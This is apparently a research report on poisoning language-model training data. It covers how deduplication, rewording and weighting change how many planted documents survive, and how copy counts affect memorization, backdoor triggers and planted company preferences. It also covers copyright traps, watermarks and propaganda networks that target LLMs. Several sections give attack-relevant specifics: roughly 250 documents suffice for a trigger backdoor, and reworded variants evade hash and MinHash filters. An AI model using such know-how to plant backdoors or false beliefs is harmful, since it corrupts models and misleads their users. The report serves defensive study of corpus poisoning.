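| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the user's instructions | The repeated text, word for word | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

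Most of the content of the harmful answers survived without the trigger, so a model trained on those pages might learn to behave harmfully when asked ordinary questions. Testers are more likely to notice this than a backdoor.

Suppose a builder keeps each original page and adds four rewritten versions. If each version preserves a false claim 65.3% of the time, one planted page becomes an average of 3.6 pages with the claim, counting the original. The 600 rewordings from the earlier example would become about 2,170 pages. Graf and colleagues made only one version of each page, so using the same rate for several versions is an assumption, and some claims may be harder to preserve than others.

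If a builder instead replaces the originals with rewritten versions, about 390 of the same 600 pages would still contain the claim, and almost no gibberish or instruction-repetition poisons would remain. However, genuine pages would also lose their exact wording, and rewriting a whole corpus takes a lot of compute.

*K2-V2* describes using a language model to write several questions and answers about each page in the high-quality part of the web data. The builders appended these to a second copy of the page. The extended copies made up about 16% of the training mix, and the builders weighted them partly by duplicate count. If they applied the weight of 3 to both the original pages and the extended copies, a well-written false page with two copies would appear six times, three of them ending with questions and answers that restate its claims.

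The builders had another model check the questions and answers for 8,000 pages, and it found that on average over 95% were supported by the page. This shows that the new text is faithful to its source, but a faithful answer also repeats any errors in the source.

Rewriting can also carry a claim into later training. *Olmo 3* turned posts and comments from academic sections of Reddit into multiple-choice questions in seven formats, and used 5.9 billion tokens of them in the stage after pretraining, which totaled about 100 billion tokens. If a false comment became one of those questions, the question's share of this stage would be about 60 times that of a text of the same length in the 5.9-trillion-token pretraining mix.

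### Limiting the extra weight

Builders can limit how much weight a planted document gains in several ways. Some are used for other reasons, but none of the work described here tested them against planted documents. The table applies five rules to the earlier examples, starting from the *K2-V2* weights and assuming one capture per posting.

| Rule | 84 texts, each posted twice on one site | 84 texts, each posted on two sites | One text posted on 1,200 sites |
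|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-V2* weights, unchanged | 252 | 252 | 10 |
| No weight above 3 | 252 | 252 | 3 |
| No weight above the number of copies | 168 | 168 | 10 |
| Count sites instead of copies | 84 | 252 | 10 |
| Count sites, with no extra weight below five | 84 | 84 | 10 |

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, gives larger clusters more weight but caps the weight of very large ones, which the corpus's builders treat as a sign of spam or standard text. The cap affects few documents, since few have that many copies. It limits the effect of mass posting but does nothing about small groups, where an attacker gains the most per posting. Never letting the weight exceed the number of copies would remove that gain. For example, the formula 1 + log₂(copies) gives a weight of 2 for two copies and about 11 for 1,000. The drawback is less repetition of pages with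 two copies, which many builders want to repeat.

**Counting site owners.** If the software weights a text by the number of different sites that carry it, repeat captures of one page and copies within one site add no weight. Nijkamp and colleagues record how many domains each document appears on, as well as how many snapshots. A domain is a rough stand-in for an owner, because one person can register many domains and thousands of independent bloggers can share one. Requiring five sites makes the rule stronger, but it lowers the weight of good pages that stay online for years on a single site. *K2-V2* calls the number of years a document persists a simple but effective sign of quality.

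Counting sites also requires a record of the deleted copies. The metadata in *TxT360* gives the address of the kept document but not the addresses of the deleted copies.

If the software counts copies before the filters run, pages that the filters would reject still add weight to the copy that stays. *K2-V2* describes filtering first. Filtering first would matter mainly for near-duplicates, since identical copies pass or fail together. It takes extra compute and conflicts with the method that Penedo and colleagues used to set weights, which needs the cluster sizes before the filters run. A builder could work out the weights with that method, then count the surviving copies again before applying them.

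Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing captures of the same page to find comments added between crawls. The first measure would also affect many ordinary blogs. The captures have to be compared before deduplication, which discards the older versions.

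## How the number of copies affects what the model learns

A model can memorize passages of a planted document word for word, or it can learn a behaviour from the document, such as favouring one company or writing gibberish after a trigger. Attackers usually want the behaviour. Most experiments on repeated text measure verbatim memorization instead, because researchers who have the training data can check whether a model's output matches it. To detect a changed preference or a hidden trigger, they have to design a test for the particular poison.

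### Memorization in older models

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, examined how strongly memorization depends on repetition. They used models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which had trained on two web datasets. The makers of both datasets had removed duplicate documents, but millions of repeated passages remained. The experiment worked as follows:

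1. Count how many times each run of 100 characters occurs in the training data.
2. Let the model generate a large amount of text without a prompt.
3. Count how often each of those runs turns up in the output, and scale the result to an output as long as the training data.

On average, the models produced a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy. A model that had memorized the data perfectly would produce it only ten times as often. If the same pattern holds for the counts between one and ten, the frequency grows with the cube of the number of copies, so a second copy makes a passage eight times as likely to appear. The models still produced repeated passages much less often than a perfect memorizer would, and they almost never produced passages that occurred once.

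Doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled the model's output of training text, whatever the number of copies. Under the cube relationship, doubling the copies should multiply that output by eight, even though both changes double how often the model sees each passage. One possible reason for the difference is that heavily copied passages tend to be notices and templates, which are easy to predict, so a model would produce them more often than their copy count alone explains.

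Kandpal and colleagues also compared two of the 1.5-billion-parameter models that Lee and colleagues had trained, one on the original C4 and one on the version without repeated passages. In a million samples from each, the model trained on the deduplicated text reproduced about one-twentieth as many distinct 400-character passages from its training data. Lee and colleagues had measured a tenfold reduction in the share of copied tokens.

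Both studies used models that are small by current standards, and Kandpal and colleagues found that the larger of two similar models reproduced more training text at every copy count. The studies' numbers are therefore a poor guide to how many copies a current model needs.

### Copy counts chosen at random

With natural duplicates, it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by inserting texts themselves and choosing the number of copies at random.

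The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each combination, they trained one model on the ordinary text and one on the same text with insertions. These included extracts from books and Wikipedia, biographies of fictional people, chats, and questions from standard tests. They typically inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep these counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the insertions. The inserted text totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

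One way to measure memorization is to check whether the model gives an inserted text a higher probability than a similar text that was not in its training data. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen inserted text ranks above a randomly chosen unseen one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the scores for models trained on 500 billion tokens.

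| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This test found almost no trace of a single copy but an obvious trace of 256 copies. The larger model needed about a quarter as many copies as the smaller one to reach a similar score.

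Keeping only one copy of a text in the whole corpus would move it from the bottom row of this table to the top. Deduplicating each shard separately does much less. In the earlier examples, about 31 copies remained with 32 shards and about 56 with 57 shards, and the 8-billion-parameter model came to memorize most texts somewhere between 16 and 64 copies. An attacker who posted 250 copies would lose more than three quarters of them but might still get the model to memorize the text.

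The size of the corpus also matters. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into a smaller and a larger corpus, so a text with 256 copies appeared about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 2 billion in the larger. At the same copy count, the model trained on the larger corpus memorized less on nearly every test. The researchers recommend diluting sensitive data with more training text, in addition to deduplication.

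Deduplication can counteract this dilution, because it shrinks the corpus around any document that had no copies. In the *Olmo 3* web pool, such a document's share rises fourfold. If a builder trains once on what remains, that is roughly the reverse of the fivefold dilution that Wei and colleagues tested. A lone document would gain little, because one copy has hardly any effect on the model with or without deduplication. The rise matters more for a family of several dozen near-duplicates that deduplication has missed.

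Both corpora are much smaller than production ones. The *Olmo 3* pretraining mix is about 12 times as large as the larger Hubble corpus. More text should raise the number of copies needed and a bigger model should lower it, so the table does not show how many copies are safe for a much larger model trained on much more text.

The number of copies needed also depends on how memorization is measured. For Wikipedia passages and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, a difference in probability was detectable at 4 copies. When the team gave the model 50 tokens of a passage and asked for the next 100 word for word, a difference appeared only at 16 copies. An auditor who checks only whether the model reproduces a planted text will miss weaker traces.

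### When the copies appear

To test the effect of timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, inserting the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The model that saw them only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, while the model that saw them only in the last quarter had memorized more than a model that saw them throughout. During training, memorization rose while the copies were appearing, peaked, and then faded.

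Shuffling the whole corpus spreads each text's copies over the training run, and an attacker can't change that. But text that enters the smaller training stage after pretraining is less diluted and closer to the end of training, so one surviving copy there probably deserves more attention than one in the general web pool. Wei and colleagues, citing Souly and colleagues, note that the order of training data affects the strength of poisoning attacks.

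### Copies that differ in a few words

Near-duplicates can undermine a count of exact copies, as they did for ELLie, one of the tests the Hubble team inserted. ELLie checks whether a model understands sentences with words left out. Many of its examples share an opening sentence and differ only in the question that follows. These passed the team's check for duplicates, so one example might occur 16 times while another with the same opening occurred 0 times. Models trained with insertions correctly answered more than half of the 0-copy examples, while models trained without insertions answered almost none. The 0-copy examples were therefore not a fair baseline, and Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study dilution.

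Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured this effect directly in *Mosaic Memory* using copyright traps, which are unique passages that a writer hides in a work to detect later whether a model trained on it. They tested slightly altered traps because deduplication can remove identical ones. They generated 100 traps of 100 tokens each and placed ten versions of each trap in one of 100 books: the original and nine copies, each with a fixed number of tokens replaced. They then trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model further on the books and tested whether it recognised the original traps.

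| Versions of each trap in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| One original | 0.59 |
| One original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |

Nine identical repeats raised the score by 0.31. Nine versions with four tokens replaced raised it by 0.28, or 90% as much, and versions with about a third of their tokens replaced raised it 29% as much. Shilov and colleagues call this mosaic memory, because the model combines overlapping fragments from different versions. The effect was stronger when the replacement tokens suited the context, as they usually do when real web pages differ in a name or a date.

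The experiment used fine-tuning on a tiny corpus of 8.7 million tokens, and each trap made up about 0.01% of the text. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to pretraining on the web. The comparison between altered and identical copies is more likely to carry over, and later work by the same group supports it. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), which announces the version published in Nature Communications, reports that copies with 10% of their text modified have 60% to 80% of the effect of exact copies. Text with half its content changed still contributed to memorization.

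If the effects add up, ten documents with 10% of their text changed would count for as much as six to eight identical copies. Exact hashing would keep all ten. MinHash would usually miss them too if one word in ten changes at random, because only about 59% of a document's 5-grams would stay intact (0.9^5) and the Jaccard similarity to the original would fall to about 0.42. With 14 bands of 8, MinHash matches such a pair only about 1% of the time. The unchanged stretches average about nine words, so a search for repeated passages of 38 words or more would rarely find one.

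Ordinary corpora contain many near-duplicates. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of passages with exact duplicates in The Pile also had at least one near-duplicate with four or fewer tokens replaced. About 10% had as many near-duplicates as exact duplicates.

If a passage has 20 identical copies and 20 near-duplicates that all differ from one another, removing only exact duplicates leaves 21 of the 40. If each near-duplicate counts for 60% to 80% of a copy, the passage had the effect of 32 to 36 copies before deduplication and has the effect of 13 to 17 afterwards. A builder who reported removing every exact duplicate would have cut the passage's effective number of copies by a little more than half.

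The finding also complicates the older studies, because a passage that Kandpal and colleagues recorded as occurring once or ten times may have had near-duplicates that they did not count. Shilov and colleagues argue that this problem affects any study of memorization that relies on naturally occurring duplicates.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

The largest controlled experiment on behaviour is by Souly and colleagues. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. With 250 documents, the models reliably wrote gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, the attack did not work reliably.

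The table uses those thresholds to estimate what deduplication would do to several families of planted documents from the earlier examples. It assumes one pass over the data and, in some rows, the *K2-V2* weights for repeating documents that had copies before deduplication.

| Planted documents | Distinct texts left | Exposure count | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 identical copies | 1 | 1, or 8 with the weights | No backdoor |
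| 250 from a 150-word template, linked documents merged | about 63 | about 63, or 70 with the weights | Probably no backdoor |
| 250 with nothing in common | 250 | 250 | Backdoor |
| 84 texts posted twice each | 84 | 84, or 252 with the weights | No backdoor without the weights; unknown with them |

The last row is uncertain because Souly and colleagues made every poisoned document different, so the number of distinct texts always equaled the number of exposures. Their results therefore cannot show which of the two has to reach 250. A model that sees 84 documents three times each might learn the trigger as well as one that sees 252 different documents. Or it might partly memorize those 84 documents and respond more weakly when a user puts the trigger in a new sentence.

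To settle this, researchers would have to keep the exposure count fixed at 250 and vary the number of distinct texts, for example 1, 10, 50 and 250. Until someone does, a builder who repeats documents in training would be prudent to judge the risk of planted text by its exposure count, which gives the higher estimate.

Wei and colleagues found that adding ordinary text weakened memorization when the number of copies was fixed, but Souly and colleagues found that it made little difference to a backdoor when the number of poisoned documents was fixed. Model size may explain part of this apparent conflict, because most of the models that saw more clean text were also larger, and larger models learn from fewer repetitions.

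That cannot be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean text for their two smaller sizes. The two measurements may also come from different points on the same curve. Even the smaller Hubble model had completely memorized its texts by 256 copies, so more clean text would have had little visible effect there, and dilution showed up mostly at lower counts. If backdoors behave the same way, adding clean text would matter most for an attack that is close to failing, such as one with about 100 documents left.

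A trigger may also be easier to learn than a passage, because the model only has to produce gibberish after it, whereas reproducing a passage requires a long series of specific words.

### Forty comments, repeated up to 26,000 times

Graf and colleagues, by contrast, ran company-preference experiments in which a model saw a few texts many times. They wrote 40 texts as poison for each pair of companies and 20 more for testing. The models came in five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

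Dividing the number of poison tokens in each run by about 2,000 (40 texts of about 50 tokens each) gives roughly how many times each text appeared. The table lists some of the runs, ordered by the number of copies. The effect is again the increase in preference over a clean model of the same size.

| Times each text appeared | Model parameters | Effect after pretraining | Effect after instruction tuning |
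|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 65 million | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 52 | 260 million | 6.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 142 | 709 million | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 260 | 1.3 billion | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 300 | 150 million | 16.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 1,300 | 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 5,200 | 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 26,000 | 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

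The test questions were new to the models, so the models had learned a preference and not only a set of sentences. The effect after pretraining rose steadily with repetition up to roughly 1,300 appearances of each text, then levelled off near 20 points. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, increasing the appearances from 2,600 to 26,000 added only 0.3 points.

On this evidence, a deduplication step that removed 90% of the copies could leave the effect unchanged. Going from 26,000 copies to 260 would remove 99% of the poison but only reduce the effect from 19.0 points to 11.2. If each of 57 shards kept its own copy, each text would appear about 57 times, which corresponds to about 6 or 7 points in the table. A single copy in the whole corpus is far below the lowest count tested, and its effect would probably be too small to measure.

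Kandpal and colleagues found a different relationship for memorization, where ten times as many copies made a passage about 1,000 times as likely to appear in the output. Here, ten times as many appearances typically added 6 to 9 points until the effect levelled off. The measures are too different for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that removing some copies protects better against verbatim reproduction than against a planted opinion.

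Instruction tuning reduced the effect more in the larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, the 260-million-parameter model about 25%, and the two largest models less than 15%. The remaining effect depended little on how many times the model had been trained on the poison. Each score comes from only 20 test questions per pair of companies, so a difference of one or two points could easily be noise.

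Later training may not always remove a planted opinion, despite this result. Graf and colleagues tuned their models on only two parts of a larger set of example conversations, so different tuning might remove more or less. Their largest model was also far smaller than the ones companies deploy. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that behaviour planted during pretraining can persist through later tuning, including safety training.

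The format of the poison made little difference in pretraining. Graf and colleagues wrote each text as a user-assistant chat, as a question and answer marked Q and A, and as unlabelled prose. At the 0.1% rate, all three formats produced increases of 17 to 21 points at every model size. After tuning, the unlabelled prose had no measurable effect in the two largest models, while the other formats still produced increases of 1 to 3 points. Deduplication that ignored the labels would treat the three versions as near-copies, but each model in this experiment saw only one version.

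### One wording or many

None of these experiments compares the same amount of poison in one wording and in many. The closest evidence is an additional test by Wei and colleagues, who replaced the repeated biographies and some of the repeated test questions with paraphrases. A text that would have occurred 64 times appeared as 64 different paraphrases. Software checked that every paraphrased biography kept all the person's details. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and compared them with models trained on exact copies.

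| Test | Exact copies | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a missing detail, given the rest of the biography (8B model) | 100% correct | 89% correct |
| Find a detail from the name alone (8B model) | Lower accuracy at high copy counts | Higher accuracy at high copy counts |
| Answer the original multiple-choice question | Accuracy rises with copies | No better than guessing |

Exact repetition worked better than paraphrasing when the prompt closely resembled the training text. When the prompt contained only a name, the 8-billion-parameter model did better when trained on many paraphrases. Wei and colleagues suggest that models memorize the wording of exact copies and the meaning of paraphrases. The advantage of paraphrases depended on the test and on model size. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not write out personal details from a name alone.

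Users ask about a subject in their own words, so testing whether a model has learned a planted false claim is more like the biography test than the reciting test. This suggests that a large model, at least, could learn the claim better from a hundred rewordings than from a hundred copies. However, the biographies described people who did not exist, so no other documents competed with them, as they would with a claim about a well-known company or medicine.

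Wei and colleagues compare their result with *Physics of Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that used smaller models and invented biographies. In those experiments, models that had read each biography in only one wording could often recite the biographies but not answer questions about them, even after training on question-answering. Models that had read each biography in several wordings could answer the questions.

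The results for test questions do not fit this pattern. Paraphrased multiple-choice questions taught neither model to answer the originals. Another test, WinoGrande, requires the model to work out which person or thing a sentence refers to. The team inserted some examples as complete sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. As the number of copies increased, models trained on the multiple-choice version got worse at the fill-in version, because repetition had taught them something specific to the multiple-choice format that misled them on the fill-in version.

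The difference may arise because a biography states its facts outright, while answering a test question requires the model to recognise the question and recall the right option. The inserted chats give a similar result. Models trained on conversations between invented users scored close to chance when asked to pick the description that fitted a username. When Wei and colleagues reversed the task and asked for the username that fitted a description, the best model was right 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing. Information that the text only implies seems much harder to learn than information it states.

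In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, the models read only 40 wordings, thousands of times each, and still preferred the favoured company in new questions. This seems to contradict the idea that a model must see a fact in many different wordings to learn it in a usable form, but 40 may be enough for a preference. Forty wordings that all support the same company already provide some variety, and testing which company's name the model assigns a higher probability is easier than asking it for a specific fact. Additional runs with 1 text and with 4,000 would have made the results easier to interpret.

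In the earlier example of a false article posted on 1,000 pages, whole-corpus deduplication of identical copies left one document with an exposure count of 2. Models learned almost nothing at that count, which is the top row of the Hubble table. When the 1,000 copies were reworded, 600 survived and the model saw each of them twice. It would probably be unable to recite any of them, so a builder who tested it for memorization would find almost no sign of the attack. But the model would have seen the claim 1,200 times, far more than the 256 paraphrases that let a large model recall a fictional person's details.

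## Whether deduplication pushes attackers toward varied text

An attacker who posts one article 1,000 times may end up with a single document in the corpus, while one who posts 1,000 rewordings may keep hundreds. Attackers who know this have a reason to stop copying and start rewording, which would leave builders with poisoned documents that are harder to find. The argument has four premises:

1. Deduplication reduces identical copies to one or a few.
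2. Varied versions survive it.
3. Varied versions cost little to produce.
4. Varied versions change the model about as much as identical copies would.

How much an attacker gains by rewording depends on the pipeline. In the earlier example of a false article, if the builder searched for duplicates in 32 random shards separately, 32 identical copies would survive instead of one. The 600 rewordings would then outnumber them by only 19 to one.

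Even if all four premises hold, they show only that rewording would help attackers, not that anyone has changed tactics because of deduplication. The best-documented case of such a change comes from people trying to protect copyrighted text.

### Copyright traps

Copyright traps, the hidden passages described in the previous section, at first relied on repeating the same text. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) proposed putting each trap in a work many times. They acknowledged that removing repeated passages would interfere with the method, but most builders deduplicated only whole documents. They also noted that removing repeated passages takes a lot of compute and might make a model worse at some tasks.

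In a follow-up the same year, three members of the team treated deduplication as the traps' main weakness and replaced the identical copies with slightly altered ones, which a model memorized almost as well. Shilov and colleagues also measured the longest run of text shared by two versions of a trap. When they changed four of a trap's 100 tokens at random, that run averaged 61 tokens, long enough for a filter with a 50-token minimum to remove. When they chose the positions differently, it averaged 41 tokens, below that minimum, and the score for recognising the trap fell only from 0.87 to 0.86.

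The owner of a trap is in much the same position as an attacker. Both control some pages, cannot see inside the builder's pipeline, and need the model to retain something. The trap designers said they changed their method because of deduplication. Testing the change took little compute, since each training run in the follow-up used about two hours of GPU time.

This evidence is limited. Shilov and colleagues judged whether the altered traps would survive deduplication by the length of the text runs the traps shared, and did not put them through a real pipeline. A trap also only has to make a model memorize particular words, whereas an attacker usually wants to change the model's behaviour or beliefs. The researchers warned that malicious actors could use similar techniques to plant misinformation, but left open whether their memorization results would apply to it.

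### Watermarks made of invented facts

A data watermark serves the same purpose as a trap. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) abandoned fixed wording, partly because deduplication can remove repeated patterns. They invented an Argentine dish called Heritage Pie, made with pheasant, okra and papaya, and had a language model write many different documents that all described it this way.

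They compared this watermark with two older kinds, using three filters and 10 million tokens from the Dolma corpus. The first filter removed repeated 50-token passages, and the second looked for near-duplicate documents. The third, which they designed to catch watermarks, looked for short runs of text that were unusually frequent or unusually hard for a language model to predict.

| Watermark | Copies | Repeated-passage filter | Near-duplicate filter | Filter aimed at watermarks |
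|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of 10 characters, inside existing documents | 10 | Survived | Survived | Detected |
| Identical 100-token passage, inside existing documents | 25 | About half removed | Survived | Detected |
| Different documents about one invented fact | 25 | Survived | Survived | Survived |

The most similar pair among the 25 documents about the pie had an edit similarity of 0.48, well below the 0.8 threshold for duplicates. This supports the premise that varied text survives deduplication, but only for a small family. In their training experiments, Cui and colleagues needed 256 or more documents to get a reliable effect at every document length they tried. A family of 256 contains about 32,600 pairs, compared with 300 in a family of 25, so its most similar pair would probably have a higher similarity.

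They tested the premise about effect by training 160-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens, with watermark documents at four levels of variety:

- one document repeated word for word;
- paraphrases of one document;
- separately written documents;
- separately written documents in different styles, such as news articles and forum threads.

The model was tested on whether it assigned higher probability to the invented facts than to false alternatives, such as a Heritage Pie from France. With few documents, more varied text had a weaker effect, but the gap between the four levels of variety became small as the number of documents grew. Rewording therefore weakens a small poisoning campaign but makes little difference to a large one.

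In a larger test, the researchers continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and 1,000 documents about the pie, then tuned it on trivia questions. The model answered questions about the pie correctly 76.5% of the time. But the pie documents made up roughly 0.5% of the added text, a far larger share than an attacker could expect in a web corpus. As with the invented biographies in *Hubble*, no true account conflicted with the invented one.

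### Paraphrase as a watermark

*Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) introduces a watermark called SPECTRA, in which the owner of a collection publishes a paraphrase of each document and keeps the original private. A language model writes ten paraphrases, and the owner picks one that is about as predictable as the original. To test a suspect model, the owner compares how predictable the published and private versions are to it, then compares the result with that of a model trained on neither version.

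The test correctly identified all four collections as training data, with 500 documents from each collection and 5 billion tokens of other text. On one collection, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the model had not trained on the documents) was 2 × 10^-12 for the model trained on them and 0.003 for the model that wasn't.

Shetty and colleagues report no test against deduplication. Ordinary deduplication would probably remove little, because the owner publishes each document once and the documents cover different subjects. For the same reason, the method is weaker evidence about poisoning than the invented facts are. It detects a small change in probabilities spread over hundreds of documents, which a user would never notice, and it does not show that the model learned any particular belief or behavior.

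It gives more evidence on how well rewording preserves meaning. Human reviewers rated how well 54 of the paraphrased documents kept their meaning, and 98% averaged at least 4 out of 5. Conversational text lost more of its structure than other kinds.

### Spammers and duplicate filters

Senders of bulk email faced a similar choice two decades ago, when mail providers began to block messages that arrived in many identical copies. *Spam* (2004), a blog post by a developer of the SpamAssassin filter, reproduces instructions from the bulk-mail program Send-Safe, which recommend a feature that makes every message slightly different because it "throws off filters that look for many copies of the same message".

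The same post describes how spammers opened an account with a provider, sent themselves test messages, and adjusted the text until the messages got through. Someone poisoning a corpus gets much less feedback, since months may pass before a model appears and builders rarely publish lists of what they removed. Builders who release their software make testing easier, but only for their own pipelines. Poisoners are therefore likely to adapt more slowly than spammers did.

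Random filler soon became a clue that a message was spam. In the news article *Random Acts of Spam*, Suresh Ramasubramanian, who managed antispam operations at the e-mail company Outblaze, explained that filters could learn to treat it as a sure sign.

Search engines are a closer parallel because they also collect web pages and look for duplicates. They rank a site higher when many pages link to it, so spammers use sites that anyone can edit to post articles linking to their own. Since search engines penalise duplicate pages, some spammers use "spinning" software, which replaces words with synonyms to produce many versions of an article.

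*DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) measured how common such rewording was. The most popular rewording program cost $77 a year, and one advertiser offered to reword and post 500 articles for $5. Rewording was cheap long before language models could do it.

Researchers analysed 632,966 English pages from wikis that spammers were known to abuse. About 36% were reworded articles and 32% were exact duplicates of other pages, even though people on spammers' forums advised against posting identical text. The 36% figure may be too high, because 27 of 72 pairs that the researchers checked by hand were mostly the same text with a different title or footer.

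This history supports a weaker version of the argument. Duplicate filters led many spammers to vary their text, but many others kept copying even when varied text was cheap and the penalty was well known. The wikis were chosen because they were heavily abused, so the percentages do not describe the web as a whole. On GoArticles, an article directory that tried to keep spam out, only 7% of pages were reworded.

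### A propaganda campaign that rewords its sources

Real influence campaigns now use language models to reword articles. Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian operation that publishes through CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites. For *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of these sites. One article still contained the model's checklist of how it had followed its instructions, which were to rewrite a source article in French, change the text while preserving its substance, leave out references to other media, and condemn French and Ukrainian leaders.

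Insikt Group, a threat research team, had earlier attributed the articles to versions of Meta's Llama 3 that the operators ran themselves. A test by Icard and colleagues was consistent with this, but equally consistent with the use of models from the French company Mistral. The most likely candidates had 8 billion parameters, few enough to run cheaply.

After setting aside exact duplicates, the researchers found that nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% in the French mainstream press. Most of this repetition would pass a near-duplicate filter. Two articles of equal length that share half their sentences have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33, and a filter with 14 bands of 8 would match them about 0.2% of the time. They would have to share about 86% of their sentences to reach a similarity of 0.75. A rule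 that counts repeated sentences across the corpus, like the one by Wang and colleagues, could still remove some of the shared text.

The operators probably asked for different wording to hide their source, not to avoid deduplication. The instruction applied to the article they were copying, and they also asked for the names of other outlets to be removed. Some campaigns would therefore produce varied text even if no corpus builder removed duplicates.

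### The Pravda network

The Pravda network looks like the opposite case. It consists of well over 100 websites that publish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project estimates in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that the network publishes more than 3 million articles a year. The organisation calls the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning the mass production and duplication of false narratives to manipulate what language models write. It inferred this purpose partly because the sites were so awkward for human readers that they seemed to be meant mainly for automated collection.

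Aksyonova, writing for the Ukrainian organisation Detector Media, reports that new articles from the Russian state broadcaster RT appear immediately on a clone site, complete with text and photographs. According to DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, 53,600 articles cite a single French-language Telegram channel as their source. Neither finding shows how much wording the Pravda network's pages share, and no published measurement seems to exist. Someone with a copy of the pages could measure this in an afternoon using standard MinHash software.

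Without it, we can only put bounds on the effect of deduplication. If each text appeared on ten sites in the same language, deduplicating a year's 3 million articles across the whole corpus would leave 300,000. Translations would add to that number, because word-matching methods can't link an article in French to the same article in Polish. So a campaign that copies heavily can still leave many distinct documents if it draws on enough sources. We also don't know how many of these pages a crawler captures and a quality filter accepts.

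Operators of a clone site risk exposure if they copy RT articles word for word, because the identical text links the clone to RT. Suppose a corpus builder blocks RT's own site but has never heard of the clone. If the builder keeps the addresses of all copies in each duplicate cluster, they can find the clone because its pages match RT articles. Rewording the articles would remove that link.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a more direct defence, used in training an open multilingual model. The developers removed the Pravda network and domains that the European Union had sanctioned, and filtered Russian-language pages by topic. They believed they were the first to use such filtering to train a language model. Blocking a domain works equally well on copied and reworded text, but only for sites the developers know about.

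Deduplication also misses material that is reworded on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counts 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A link does not show that the page repeats the claim, since an editor may cite a false story to refute it. But a claim that an editor has summarised is already in different words, and it carries Wikipedia's reputation.

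### Live search and training

Many chatbots search the web while answering, so they can repeat the network's claims from pages that were never in a training corpus, even though such repetition is often taken as evidence of poisoning. Deduplicating the corpus has no effect on this route.

In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream outlets do not. Each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. Some questions concerned very recent claims, such as the supposed capture of a Ukrainian village in July 2026, and the models named Russian sources they had found by searching.

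The researchers then blocked 191 sites from Claude's search results. Across 34 matched questions, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 to 1. The number that agreed with the claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, but the sample is too small to show whether blocking changed agreement. If it did not, other sites may have carried the same claims, or the model may have learned them in training. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

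Other estimates combine the two routes. The American Sunlight Project calculated that chatbots in the European Union give at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It multiplied together estimates of how many people use chatbots for news, how often they ask about Ukraine, and how many questions they ask per visit, then applied an 18% rate of Russian influence from another organisation's tests. That rate does not separate what a model found from what it had learned.

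The Institute for Strategic Dialogue notes in *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro Russia Pravda network* that some studies found leading models repeat the Pravda network's narratives up to 33% of the time, while its own study found that popular models rarely cite the network's links. Both findings could be right, because the network republishes claims that also appear elsewhere, and a model that learned a claim in training has no link to cite.

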